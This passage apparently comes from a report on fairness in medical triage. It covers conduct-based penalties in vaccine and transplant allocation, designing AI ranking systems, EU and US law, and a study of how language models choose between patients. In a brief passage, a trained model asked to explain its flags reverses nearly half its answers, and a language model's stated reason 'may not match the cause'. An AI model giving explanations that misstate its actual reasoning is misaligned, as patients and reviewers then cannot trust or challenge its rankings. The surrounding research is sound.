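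The penalty would be easy to miss in an audit because the new plan deducted nothing for a conviction and treated prisoners the same as people in homeless shelters. The state had removed a valid measure of need, apparently because prisoners would benefit from it, and people in shelters lost out as well. An auditor therefore has to check which known risks a rule leaves out. Colorado could have followed the nine states, including California, Utah and Massachusetts, that CBS News lists as putting prisoners among the first to be vaccinated.

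### Smokers in New Jersey's vaccine plan

In setting priority for COVID-19 vaccines, New Jersey kept smoking as a valid measure of need even though many people disapproved of smokers. From January 14, 2021, the state offered vaccines to people aged 16 to 64 with at least one of ten high-risk conditions, including smoking. *New Jersey faces backlash for giving smokers priority COVID-19 vaccine access* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that about 2 million smokers became eligible before teachers and public transit workers. State officials said they were following federal guidance, which listed smoking because it made severe illness more likely.

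Some critics objected that smokers had chosen their risk, which is an argument from fault. Esther Choo, an emergency physician, called this a "judgmental slippery slope" in remarks that Scary Mommy quotes from The Washington Post. New Mexico and Texas made people with other high-risk conditions eligible but left smokers out. If smoking was as dangerous as those conditions, the states were penalizing smokers.

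Other critics compared smokers with teachers, who meet many people at work. This is a better objection because it concerns risk. If a teacher is twice as likely to catch the virus as a smoker, and the smoker is twice as likely to become severely ill once infected, their overall risks of severe illness are equal. Putting smokers first would then need another reason. A state could decide the order by estimating both risks, without considering whether anyone chose to smoke.

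Smoking can therefore raise a patient's priority for a vaccine and also justify a short delay before routine surgery. Both rules depend on how smoking affects the patient's need or the result of treatment.

### Vaccination requirements for transplants

Transplant programs have a stronger medical reason to consider vaccination than the Texas task force had. Anti-rejection drugs suppress the immune system, which makes infections more dangerous. The drugs can also weaken the response to vaccines, so it is best to vaccinate patients before the operation. Guidance from three transplant societies, ISHLT, AST and ASTS (2022), cites a study in which two doses were 59% effective in transplant patients. Infections after vaccination were more common and more severe in these patients than in the general population.

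Transplant programs differed on whether to require the COVID-19 vaccine. UW Medicine in Seattle, which already required vaccines against hepatitis B and influenza, required it in 2021, while Northwestern Medicine in Chicago only encouraged it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Two patients' cases became widely known in early 2022. The Hospitalist reports that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston took a 31-year-old man off its heart transplant list after he declined the vaccine, and that a 38-year-old man in North Carolina said he had been denied a kidney for the same reason.

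The Congressional Research Service's *Organ Transplant Candidacy and COVID-19 Vaccination Status* (2022) explains that US transplant centers generally set their own policies. At least some have relaxed them. By September 2024, University of Michigan Health (2024) encouraged but did not require heart, liver, kidney and pancreas candidates to keep their COVID-19 vaccinations up to date. In Canada, BC Transplant's *COVID-19 vaccine update for transplant recipients* notes that outcomes for transplant patients who catch the virus have improved since early in the pandemic. A requirement should loosen as the risk falls. But the general case for vaccinating candidates remains, and BC Transplant's *Pre-Transplant Vaccination Guidelines* (2026) warns that preventable infections are spreading at epidemic rates while more people refuse vaccines.

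A vaccination requirement concerns future risk, and most patients can meet it with an injection. The difficulty is what to do with a patient who still refuses. Suppose a heart transplant would raise a patient's chance of surviving the next year from 40% to 90% with the vaccine, or to 86% without it. Refusal reduces the expected benefit from 50 percentage points to 46. A deduction of 4 points would match that loss, but removing the patient from the list far exceeds it. UW Medicine exempted patients with a medical contraindication, and an exempt patient would face the same risk as one who refused. A program that accepts the first patient and rejects the second can't justify the difference by that risk alone. It could argue that a firm requirement leads hesitant patients to get vaccinated, which makes their own transplants safer. That may be true, but a patient who still refuses doesn't get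 a heart.

### Priority for health workers and living donors

Many pandemic plans gave health workers priority for vaccination. New Jersey started with them on December 15, 2020, a month before it reached smokers. One defense of this priority is that health workers are useful to others, since a healthy nurse can treat more patients. Another is reciprocity for the risks they take. The two defenses can favor different people. A nurse hired yesterday is as useful as one who has worked through the pandemic, but has taken fewer risks. A nurse who has just retired after a year on a COVID-19 ward has a claim based on reciprocity but not on usefulness.

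Usefulness is a much weaker reason to give health workers priority for ventilators. In the study by Grapsa and colleagues, patients who survived typically spent 27 days in intensive care and 38 in the hospital. A nurse that ill would probably return to work too late to help in the same surge. *Needs to address clinicians' moral distress in treating unvaccinated COVID-19 patients* mentions priority for front-line clinicians only as a secondary consideration, after need and likely benefit. A hospital that gave them priority for ventilators would mostly have to justify it by reciprocity, or by the hope that promising care keeps staff at work. It would also have to explain why the promise covers nurses but not the cleaners on the same ward.

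Living organ donors have a more specific claim to priority. According to the Kidney Transplantation Committee, an older US policy gave living donors four extra points if they later needed a kidney. In December 2019, the transplant network's board approved a further increase in their priority as part of a wider kidney reform (OPTN, 2019). *Living Organ Donation* describes the priority as both an incentive to donate and a protection for donors.

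There are two persuasive reasons to give living kidney donors priority if they later need a transplant. Each donor has taken one patient off the waiting list, so even a donor who later receives a kidney has not reduced the number available to others. Donors have also given up a kidney that would have protected them if the other one failed. Priority partly makes up for that loss, which money can't do where buying a kidney is illegal.

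### Israel's priority for registered donors

Israel gives priority to people who have only promised to donate. Jacob Lavee, the heart surgeon who led the committee behind the policy, traced it to a patient at the top of the heart waiting list who told him he would refuse to donate a relative's organs because of his beliefs and his rabbi's advice. In *How did organ donation in Israel become a club membership model?*, Boas (2023) quotes Lavee expressing anger at such "free riders", who accept organs but won't give them. Slides from Sheba Medical Center, Lavee's hospital, list "Penalize 'free riding'" as one of the law's aims.

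The system took effect in 2012. Elalouf, Pliskin and Kogut (2020), in *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, give the points for kidneys:

| Patient | Extra points |
|---|---|
| Donated an organ while alive, or has a parent, child or sibling whose organs the family agreed to donate after death | 3.5 |
| Signed a donor card at least three years before joining the waiting list | 2 |
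| Has not signed, but a close relative did at least three years before | 1 |

For kidneys, the card can do more than break ties between patients with similar medical needs, which is how supporters often describe it. In one of the cases that Elalouf and colleagues scored, a registered 40-year-old tied with an unregistered 20-year-old at 3.9 points each, so the card made up for a 20-year difference in age. Ynet's *For the first time in five years, Israel’s organ transplant waiting list* (2026) reports that the card moved 131 patients up the list in 2025, when Israeli hospitals performed 622 transplants.

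The policy may have increased donation. Stoler, Kessler and colleagues (2016), in *Incentivizing Authorization for Deceased Organ Donation With Organ Allocation Priority*, compared the years before and after the state publicized it. The share of families who agreed to donate a dead relative's organs rose from 45.0% to 55.1%. But the number of donors per million people hardly changed, averaging 9.0 in 2006–2010 and 9.2 in 2011–2015. Stoler and colleagues consider that number a poor measure because factors unrelated to the policy affect it. One may be a law on brain death passed at the same time, after which the number of doctors certified to determine brain death fell from 210 to 102. The publicity itself may explain part of the rise in consent. Berzon (2018), in *Israel’s 2008 Organ Transplant Law*, notes that new registrations jumped during the campaigns and then dropped.

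Berzon calls the policy punitive because it passes over patients who never signed a card, many of them out of ignorance or apathy. Singapore instead treats people as donors unless they opt out, and lowers the priority of those who do, so its penalty falls on people who made a decision. Berzon also objects that patients with large families have more chances to gain points from relatives. Boas adds that the policy disadvantages ultra-Orthodox Jews who don't accept brain death as death and so can't sign in good conscience. Many of them are willing to help in another way. In a sample of 209 volunteers from an organization that arranges kidney donations by living people, 27% were ultra-Orthodox.

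*Ten years of Israel's organ transplant law* defends the system, partly because the points apply only after medical need has been considered. The public seems lukewarm about giving donors priority. In Elalouf and colleagues' survey of 604 Jewish Israelis, 43.9% chose donor status as the least important criterion for allocating organs, and registered donors were almost as likely to choose it as everyone else.

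### Banning penalties but keeping rewards

The best argument against keeping any of these rewards is that, as with the two kidney patients, a bonus for one patient has the same effect as an equal deduction from the other. Reciprocity is also hard to limit. Berzon cites the bioethicist Yechiel Bar Ilan, who asks why a system that rewards donor cards should not also favor blood donors, non-smokers or hospital volunteers. Vaccinated patients protected other people too, so the same reasoning supports putting them ahead of unvaccinated patients in a tie. The Hastings Center essay takes this argument seriously but warns that people would see the reward as a punishment and might become more hesitant about vaccines.

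The best reply is that the arithmetic assumes a fixed supply, while rewards for donation may increase it. Suppose 100 patients need a liver, half of them are registered donors, and 40 livers are available. Without priority, each patient has a 40% chance. Now suppose priority raises the registered patients' chance to 60%, which uses 30 livers. If the policy also raises the supply to 50, the other 20 livers go to the unregistered patients, whose chance is still 40%, so nobody is worse off. If the supply rises only to 44, their chance falls to 28%, and the reward leaves them worse off. The Israeli figures don't establish which case is closer to the truth.

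If the wish to influence other people's behavior can justify a bonus for donors, it could also justify a penalty for smokers, provided the penalty worked. A rule-maker can answer that such a penalty probably wouldn't work and would leave the smokers who fell ill worse off. By the same standard, a donor bonus should have to leave unregistered patients no worse off than they would be without it.

On that basis, a rule-maker who bans penalties can consistently keep early vaccines for working health staff, because that priority depends on the work they will do. Priority for living kidney donors is also defensible, since it makes up for a loss and leaves other patients no worse off overall. The rule-maker should drop a tie-breaker for vaccinated patients, because it only ranks people by their past conduct. Priority for signing a donor card is the hardest to reconcile with the ban, and so far the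 evidence for it is too weak. A rule-maker who wants it anyway should write it down as an exception, with a fixed number of points and a date for checking whether it has disadvantaged unregistered patients.

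## Writing the rule that an AI system will follow

A committee that has settled what to do about drinking, disability and donor cards still has to turn its decisions into instructions for a computer. Several of the remaining choices look purely technical, such as which outcome the software predicts and how it breaks ties between patients, but any of them can bring back a penalty that the committee meant to exclude.

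### Choosing what the system predicts

In software that schedules medical appointments, an accurate prediction can lead to a penalty. Missed visits leave doctors idle, so many clinics book two patients into some slots. Newer systems pick those patients by predicting who is likely to miss the visit. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites simulations in which its strategy outperformed overbooking by a fixed percentage.

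Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more visits than other patients. In standard scheduling software, a trained model estimates each patient's chance of showing up, and a second program then looks for the schedule that minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. The resulting schedule puts the patients least likely to come into double-booked slots, or into the slots right after them.

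Suppose two patients share a 30-minute slot and each has a 50% chance of coming. Both will come only a quarter of the time, so the clinic rarely runs late. But a patient who comes has a 50% chance of finding the other one there, and then an even chance of being the one who waits 30 minutes. The average wait for a patient who comes is therefore 7.5 minutes. A patient who had the first slot of the day to themselves wouldn't wait at all.

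With the standard method, Black patients in the clinic's data waited about 30% longer than others. The predictions were accurate, and reserving a slot does have less expected benefit when the patient is unlikely to attend. But a patient already in the waiting room needs the doctor as much as anyone else, so the longer wait penalizes them for visits they missed. In INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release about the study, co-author Shannon Harris blames many missed visits on "socioeconomic issues that are out of their control", such as a lack of transport.

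Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, compare four ways to close the gap:

| Change to the software | Remaining gap in waiting time | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Make no individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Remove inputs such as zip code and employment | 10% | 4% |
| Minimize the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
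| Minimize the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

The last option worked best. It kept the accurate predictions and changed only the goal of the second program.

A triage rule can't simply copy that correction. Giving one patient a better appointment slot makes others wait some minutes longer, but giving one a higher place in the queue for a ventilator may mean that somebody else dies. Shanklin and colleagues also mention US guidance from 2019 that discouraged using data such as race in critical tasks like diagnosis, and triage is surely more critical than scheduling. But their division of the software into two parts, one that predicts what will happen to each patient and one that turns the predictions into a ranking, is useful for triage as well. A committee should write and check the two parts separately, because either can contain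 a penalty.

The system should predict a number that the committee would defend to a patient who ranked low. For a ventilator, that could be how much the ventilator raises the patient's chance of leaving the hospital alive. Past referrals and admissions are bad targets because they reflect earlier doctors' preferences, and attendance is a bad target because predicting it means predicting the patient's conduct.

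The chance of survival without treatment is harder to estimate for some treatments than for others. Patients who need a ventilator almost always die without one, so the gain is close to the chance of survival with it. But many patients survive without an intensive care bed, and those who went without one in ordinary times were often too well or too ill to benefit. A model trained on their records could badly misjudge how a typical patient would do without the bed. The developers should say how they estimated this chance, and the system shouldn't rank patients for whom they have no good estimate.

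### Sorting the inputs into three lists

The committee should next place every fact that the system might use on one of three lists. For ventilators in an emergency, the lists might look like this:

| Allowed | Allowed only through a validated effect on survival | Barred |
|---|---|---|
| Current blood oxygen, blood pressure and organ function, adjusted for the patient's usual condition | Age | Criminal record |
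| Diagnosis of the current illness | Chronic illness | Income, insurance and occupation |
| Response to treatment so far | Recent smoking or drinking | Race and religion |
| | Date of last vaccination | Quality-of-life weights and judgments of character |

The middle list needs the most work. A fact on it may affect the ranking only by changing the predicted gain, never through a separate deduction. The evidence for that change has to come from patients like those competing for the treatment. Vaccination would currently fail this test because the studies of critically ill patients disagree. Drinking might pass for one organ but not another. Each entry also needs a date for reviewing its evidence, and the model must be able to raise a prediction as well as lower it.

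Deleting a barred field doesn't remove its influence if other fields can stand in for it. The scheduling software still produced a 10% gap without zip codes or employment data, because patients' records of missed visits were correlated with race.

As a simplified example, suppose uninsured patients have survived an illness 10 percentage points less often than insured ones because hospitals sent them home too early, and the committee bars the model from using insurance status. Of the patients who often missed appointments, 60% are uninsured, compared with 10% of everyone else. Missing appointments has no effect of its own on survival. The model will still predict survival 6 points below the insured rate for patients who often missed appointments, and 1 point below it for everyone else. Patients who often missed appointments therefore get a prediction 5 points lower than other patients do,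 even if they are insured and no hospital sent them home early.

Developers can reduce the problem by including insurance status while they train the model and then entering the same value for every patient when the model ranks them. In this example, the model would attribute all 10 points to insurance and none to missed appointments, so the 5-point penalty would disappear. In a more complicated model, part of the penalty may remain. The hospital should therefore keep barred facts in a separate file that the ranking program can't read, and use them only to test the results.

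### Keeping the wording of notes out of the ranking

Doctors' and nurses' notes contain useful facts, but their wording can affect how a language model ranks a patient. Recent results suggest that screening notes for stigmatizing language would be an unreliable way for a hospital to solve this.

Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, trained a language model to find stigmatizing wording about addiction in intensive care notes. It was 97.2% accurate on a test set in which about half the notes contained such wording. They also tested it on notes from another health system, using macro F1, a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The model scored 0.978 on a balanced sample from that system, but 0.759 on a set of 288,130 notes of which only 0.72% had been labeled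 stigmatizing.

The drop occurs mostly because stigmatizing notes are rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 98% of stigmatizing notes and 98% of the others. If 720 of 100,000 notes are stigmatizing, it catches about 706 of them but also flags about 1,986 harmless notes, so roughly three out of four flags are false alarms.

Small models without special training do much worse. The most accurate setup in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) caught 94.1% of stigmatizing notes but correctly cleared only 47.4% of neutral ones. A smaller model without examples in its instructions cleared 99.7% of neutral notes but caught only 2% of stigmatizing ones. The models sometimes flagged ordinary medical phrases about controlled diabetes.

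Having AI write the notes doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, studied two commercial products that listen to a visit and draft the note. They compared 66,297 drafted sections from clinics at the University of California, Irvine with the versions clinicians signed. Terms from a list of stigmatizing language appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed versions. Clinicians removed 4,014 such terms and added 7,253.

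These figures probably overstate the amount of stigma, because the most common match on the 251-term list was "control", which accounted for about a third of all matches in the drafts and often has an innocent medical meaning. But clinicians also added some plainly judgmental terms, including "unreliable" and "poor historian", which describes a patient who gives a confusing account of their illness, even as they deleted words such as "drunk" and "unpleasant". A clinician's review of the draft is therefore not a dependable way to remove stigmatizing language from a note.

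Keeping the notes away from the ranking program is safer. A language model can read them and fill in a short form, and the program can rank patients using only the form. The form might record the date of the patient's last drink, whether anyone has offered treatment, and the latest kidney result. The model would record "refuses to stop drinking" as current drinking, with no mention of whether treatment was offered. It would record "still drinking, no treatment offered so far" as current drinking, with "no" for treatment offered. The form leaves out the reproach, and the gap in the first record gives staff a reason to ask the patient about treatment.

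The form should include only facts that two careful readers would report the same way. Unstable housing is a better entry than a patient's insight into their disease, which the model in the study by Robitschek and colleagues extracted much less reliably. Each answer should come with the passage that supports it, so that a person can check it. The form must allow "not recorded" as an answer, and that answer must not lower the patient's rank.

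This design loses some information. A nurse's remark that a patient looks much worse than an hour ago may be an early warning that no form would capture. The hospital can have staff measure the patient again immediately after such a remark, and the program can then use the new measurements.

### Ties and refusals to rank

A prediction model may give two patients survival chances of 61.3% and 61.1%, a difference that means very little. The committee has to decide how close two predictions must be to count as a tie.

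Treating patients as tied whenever their predicted gains are within a fixed margin can produce contradictions. Suppose patients A, B and C have predicted gains of 70, 67 and 64 points, and the margin is 5. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A beats C. Fixed bands avoid the contradiction, but a patient with 69.9 points may then lose to one with 70.1. When one ventilator is available, a better rule is to hold a lottery among everyone within 5 points of the highest prediction. A and B would have an equal chance, and C would wait for the next ventilator, when the program would repeat the procedure with the remaining patients.

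Breaking a tie between two patients by lottery lowers expected survival only slightly, by at most 2.5 percentage points compared with always choosing the patient with the higher prediction. Over 100 such ties, that is no more than two or three additional deaths on average, and the true number may be smaller because the predictions are uncertain. The committee should base the margin that defines a tie on the model's measured error, so that tiny, unreliable differences don't determine who lives but real differences in benefit still count.

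Order of arrival is a worse tie-breaker than a random draw because it favors people who live near the hospital or own a car. Breaking ties by fault or good conduct would bring back the criteria that the committee excluded. The program should record each draw so that nobody can repeat it until a preferred patient wins.

The system should not rank a patient if a required measurement is missing, if two sources in the record conflict on an important fact, or if it has no information on whether a patient who doesn't speak has ever been able to. It also should not rank a patient if the developers tested the model on nobody similar, which might happen when the patient is pregnant or has a rare disease. In these cases a clinician has to make the estimate.

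Many programs fill a missing value with zero or put an incomplete record at the end of a list. Either could be fatal here, most often for patients whose records are thin because they have had little medical care. The rule should hold the decision open until a clinician has seen the patient, with a short deadline and a named person on duty. If the decision can't wait, the clinician should rank all the competing patients by the same written criteria.

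### Reasons, review and appeal

The system should give a reason whenever a fact lowers a patient's predicted gain. The reason should name the fact, its source and date, the size of the effect, and what would change it. For example, it might say, "Severe heart failure, shown on the March 3 heart scan, lowers predicted survival by 6 points compared with the same patient without heart failure. Update this estimate after a new scan." A patient or doctor can dispute every part of that statement, which isn't possible with a label like "high-risk patient."

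A person should confirm each ranking before it affects treatment, but review alone guarantees little. The clinicians in the Irvine study reviewed every AI draft before signing it and still added more listed terms than they removed. Reviewers therefore need specific tasks, such as comparing the extracted facts with the supporting passages and checking the patient's usual condition. They should be able to overrule the system, but only for a written reason that the rule allows. Otherwise a reviewer who thinks drinkers deserve less care could still penalize them. The hospital should later check whether reviewers lowered the rankings of patients with a history of drinking, drug use or imprisonment more often than those of similar patients without one.

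Patients also need a way to object. Some appeals concern facts, as when a patient quit smoking last year but the record still lists them as an active smoker. Others challenge the rule itself, perhaps because it treats a stable disability as a sign of poor survival. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide both kinds of appeal.

The appeal procedure has to fit the time available. A transplant program can notify a patient in writing and hear an appeal within weeks. If it finds a mistake, it should restore any waiting time the patient lost. A hospital with one free ventilator may have only minutes, which is enough time for a relative to correct a fact by phone but not to argue about the rule. An independent panel can review the hospital's decisions every few days during the emergency and change the rule for later patients. That review can't help a patient who has already died,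 which is a strong reason to publish the rule and invite objections before an emergency.

### Formula, trained model or language model

The same policy can be a written formula, a trained risk model or instructions to a language model. These forms differ in how easily someone can find a penalty in them and explain a result.

| | Written formula | Trained risk model | Language model with instructions |
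|---|---|---|---|
| Likely place for a hidden penalty | A line of the formula, or its inputs | Patterns in past records | Wording of the notes or instructions, or earlier training |
| Same record, same result | Yes | Usually, until developers retrain it | Not necessarily |
| Reason for a lower rank | Exact | Usually an approximation | Generated text that may not match the cause |
| How to change it | Edit the formula | Retrain and test again | Change the instructions or the model, then test again |

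When Sethi and colleagues asked their trained model to explain its answers on 93 notes that it had apparently flagged by mistake, it reversed its original answer in 45 cases. A patient who asked such a system why they ranked low might get an explanation for a different ranking.

Language models can also rank inconsistently. A common method is to show a model two patients at a time, ask which is more urgent, and combine the answers into a list. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested three models this way for two kinds of consistency, using records of emergency department visits and of homeless people who needed housing.

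One concerns contradictions within a single run. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no list can satisfy all three answers. Pokharel and colleagues count these circular triads and calculate:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triads ÷ largest possible number)

A value of 1 means the answers contain no contradictions. Five patients form ten groups of three, of which at most five can be circular, so one circular triad gives ζ = 0.8. With many patients, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triads that are circular. Random answers make about a quarter of triads circular, so ζ falls to about 0.

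The other kind concerns agreement between two runs, for which they use Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Identical lists have a τ of 1. If two runs disagree about one pair in ten, τ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

On the emergency records, the Llama model's judgments had the fewest contradictions within a run, but its lists agreed least from one run to the next. The Qwen model had the most contradictions and the most agreement between runs, and DeepSeek was in the middle on both measures. A hospital that checked only one kind of consistency could choose the model that was worst on the other. Comparing more patients made the final lists more stable but didn't reduce the rate of contradictions. The method is also laborious because 500 patients form 124,750 pairs, of which the researchers used about 40%.

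All three models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so larger ones may do better. But even perfect consistency would not make a ranking fair. Pokharel and colleagues point out that these measures can't detect a judge that is biased in the same way every time. For example, a model that always put former drinkers last could score 1 on both measures.

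A formula that gives each patient one number can't produce circular triads, because if A has more points than B and B has more than C, then A has more than C. The best arrangement is therefore for a language model to fill in the form, a trained model to estimate survival, and a short published formula to turn the estimates into a ranking. Someone can then test each part separately and trace mistakes more easily.

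### Legal limits in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain forms of social scoring since February 2025. It covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behavior or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavorable treatment in an unrelated setting, or to unfavorable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behavior. A triage system that gave patients lower priority for unpaid fines or old convictions could well violate the ban.

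It is less clear whether the ban covers a deduction for drinking, because information about drinking often comes from medical care. Whether the ban applies also depends on how the treatment compares with the seriousness of the behavior, while the test for a punitive criterion is how the treatment compares with the behavior's effect on need and benefit. A deduction could therefore be lawful under this provision and still be punitive.

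The Act also classes some systems as high-risk and imposes requirements on them, such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) includes in this class software that prioritizes patients in emergency departments, even if it makes no diagnosis. The emergency category doesn't include appointment scheduling, so it probably wouldn't cover the kind of overbooking software that made Black patients wait longer. A separate category covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care, and the Commission's examples include software that prioritizes people for limited hours of home care.

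These duties do not apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Triage software that counts as a medical device may have until August 2, 2028, the date for high-risk AI in regulated products (Eglovitch, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, 2026). Devices generally fall in that group if an independent body has to approve them. The ban on social scoring already applies to both kinds of system.

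The same law makes it easier to test for bias. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), hospitals that use high-risk systems and the companies that develop them may process sensitive data such as race or religion to find and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including artificial or anonymous records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Keeping barred facts in a separate test file fits these conditions better than leaving them in the ranking program.

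In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) used the anti-discrimination provision of the Affordable Care Act to regulate "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes paper scoring charts as well as software. Since May 2025, the regulation has required hospitals that receive federal health money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Courts have blocked other parts of the regulation, and HHS can revise it, so a hospital should confirm the current text before using a system.

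The US regulation doesn't list past conduct among those inputs. The regulation could still help a patient whose drinking amounts to a disability, or expose a rule that uses conduct as a proxy for race. A hospital that wants to exclude penalties for conduct in general has to say so in its own rule.

### A model specification for ventilators

The following rule is for a hospital that has run short of ventilators in a declared emergency. It leaves out fault, quality of life and survival after discharge.

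1. **Use:** Rank adults who need a ventilator, only while the official emergency declaration is in force. Never reassign a ventilator that a patient owns and brought from home.
2. **Prediction:** Estimate the chance of leaving the hospital alive with a ventilator, minus the chance without one.
3. **Allowed facts:** Use current measurements, the current diagnosis and the response to treatment. Compare patients who have disabilities with their own usual condition.
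4. **Conditional facts:** Use age, chronic illness, smoking, drinking or vaccination only inside the survival estimate, and only with evidence from similar patients. Make no separate deductions.
5. **Barred facts:** Do not use criminal record, income, insurance, occupation, race, religion, character or quality of life. Test other inputs for their influence.
6. **Notes:** Extract listed facts and their supporting passages. Do not let the ranking program read the notes.
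7. **Ties:** Hold a recorded lottery among all patients within 5 percentage points of the highest estimate.
8. **Refusal:** If a required fact is missing or the model was not tested on similar patients, call the clinician on duty and hold the decision open for up to 15 minutes.
9. **Reasons and review:** State the source and size of every reduction. A clinician outside the treating team confirms the ranking or records an allowed reason for changing it.
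10. **Appeal and expiry:** Correct factual errors at once, send other objections to an independent panel within 48 hours, and suspend the rule after 90 days unless new tests support it.

The 5 points, 15 minutes, 48 hours and 90 days are starting values. A hospital should adjust the margin to its model's error and test the deadlines in a drill, because a clinician responsible for thirty patients may not be able to examine one of them within 15 minutes.

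## What language models do when asked to choose between patients

Under the ventilator rule, language models only fill in a form, and a formula ranks the patients. A hurried clinician could instead ask a chatbot which of two patients should get the last bed, and researchers have tested models on many such questions. When two patients differ only in a past unhealthy habit, most recent models ignore it and would choose at random, while most people would count it against the patient. Older models, which had less information about the patients' prospects, usually favored the one who drank less.

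### The kidney experiment of August 2026

Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models, the newest from April 2026. They tested seven both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, for a total of 19 configurations. The cases and questions came from *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?* (Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed people recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks.

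In the first set of cases, two patients need the same kidney, and whoever misses out will probably die within a year. They are alike except that Patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly. Patient A gets the kidney because of B's habit. People and models then rated B's responsibility from 1 (definitely not responsible) to 5 (definitely responsible):

| B's responsibility for | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
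|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Missing out on the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

Across all 19 configurations, the average rating for the habit was 4.43, almost exactly the human figure. Both people and models held B less responsible for missing out if B had quit after the diagnosis, by 0.79 points among people and 0.89 among models. Some of this reduction may reflect an assumption that quitting improved B's prospects, which these cases did not specify.

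In the second set, B has quit, and the doctor considers a relapse unlikely and expects B to recover as well and live as long as A. The respondent can give the kidney to A, give it to B, or decide randomly. Because the patients' prospects are equal, any preference for A penalizes B.

Among people, 67.6% chose A and 3.2% chose B. Reasoning models chose A only 9.4% of the time and the other models 24.7%, and most configurations chose randomly in nearly every trial. Counting each random decision as half a chance for B gives the size of the penalty:

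| Who decides | Share choosing A | B's chance of the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67.6% | 18% |
| Reasoning models | 9.4% | At least 45% |
| Other models | 24.7% | At least 37% |

A rule that ignored fault would give B a 50% chance. People lowered that chance by about 32 percentage points, and reasoning models by no more than 5. The type of habit made no real difference to either group's choices, whereas jurors in the older American survey were harder on people who injected drugs than on smokers.

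Chan and colleagues found signs of blame in respondents' answers, although some people may have chosen A as the safer choice because they doubted the doctor's forecast. The researchers told some of the 445 respondents that B had known the risk, others that B hadn't known but could easily have found out, and the rest that B had no easy way to learn of it. About 70% of the first two groups gave A the kidney, compared with 62% of the third. In the statistical analysis, this difference arose almost entirely because respondents thought a patient without access to the information was less at fault.

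On a scale from 1 to 7, models' agreement that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's habit averaged 5.6, while people's averaged 3.9. The human average is close to the neutral point of 4, so the public is divided on whether the penalty is fair, though two-thirds of respondents imposed it.

Hosseini and colleagues report a "judgment-consequence gap", in which models judge responsibility as people do but won't act on the judgment. This slightly oversimplifies the result, because models and people also differed in judging fault. Asked whether missing the kidney was B's own fault, models averaged 2.9 out of 7 and people averaged 4.8. Much of that difference comes from the cases in which B could not have known the risk, but models also assigned less fault than people when B did know. So the disagreement starts before anyone allocates the kidney, at the step from "B caused this" to "B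 should bear the consequences".

### What the patient knew

Models were much more sensitive than people to whether B could have known the risk. These are the models' average ratings on the seven-point scale:

| Statement | B knew the risk | B had no access to the information |
|---|---|---|
| B was responsible for the habit | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 |
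| Missing the kidney was B's own fault | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Deciding on the basis of the habit would be unfair | 5.30 | 6.21 |

People's average ratings varied by at most 0.61 points. Models gave nearly the same answers about a patient who had received false reassurance as about one who had no information, and it hardly mattered whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI system.

The models also gave A the kidney more often when B had known the risk (24.2% of trials) than when B had no access to the information (7.5%). B's medical prospects were the same in both cases, so the difference probably reflects blame. Some models therefore penalize conduct, but only in a minority of choices and mainly when the patient knew the risk.

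What a patient knew twenty years ago has no bearing on how much they need a kidney now or how well it will work. A hospital that let a model consider that knowledge would bring fault back into a ranking meant to ignore it. This is true even if the aim is to excuse uninformed patients, which may seem humane, particularly since poor communities often have less access to health information.

### The exceptions

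Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, chose A almost every time and never chose randomly, so it penalized B more heavily than people did. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern overall, but it gave the kidney to B in about 20% of trials. That is hard to justify when the patients differ only in B's harmful habit.

A model's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose A in 32.8% of trials without extended reasoning and in 1.7% with it. Extended reasoning is slower and costs more, so a hospital that turned it off to save money could introduce a penalty without changing the model's instructions.

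The researchers repeated the experiment with a costly lung cancer drug and with hip replacement surgery. In the hip case, smoking raised the risk of infection and slow healing after the operation, which is a forward-looking reason to consider it, although it had not caused the patient's arthritis. Models chose the non-smoker in 23% of hip trials, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer, but the difference varied too much across models to be statistically significant. Most of it came from two models running without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose randomly in the kidney and lung cases but picked the non-smoker in 85% of hip trials, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the non-smoker in 33% of kidney trials and 73% of hip trials.

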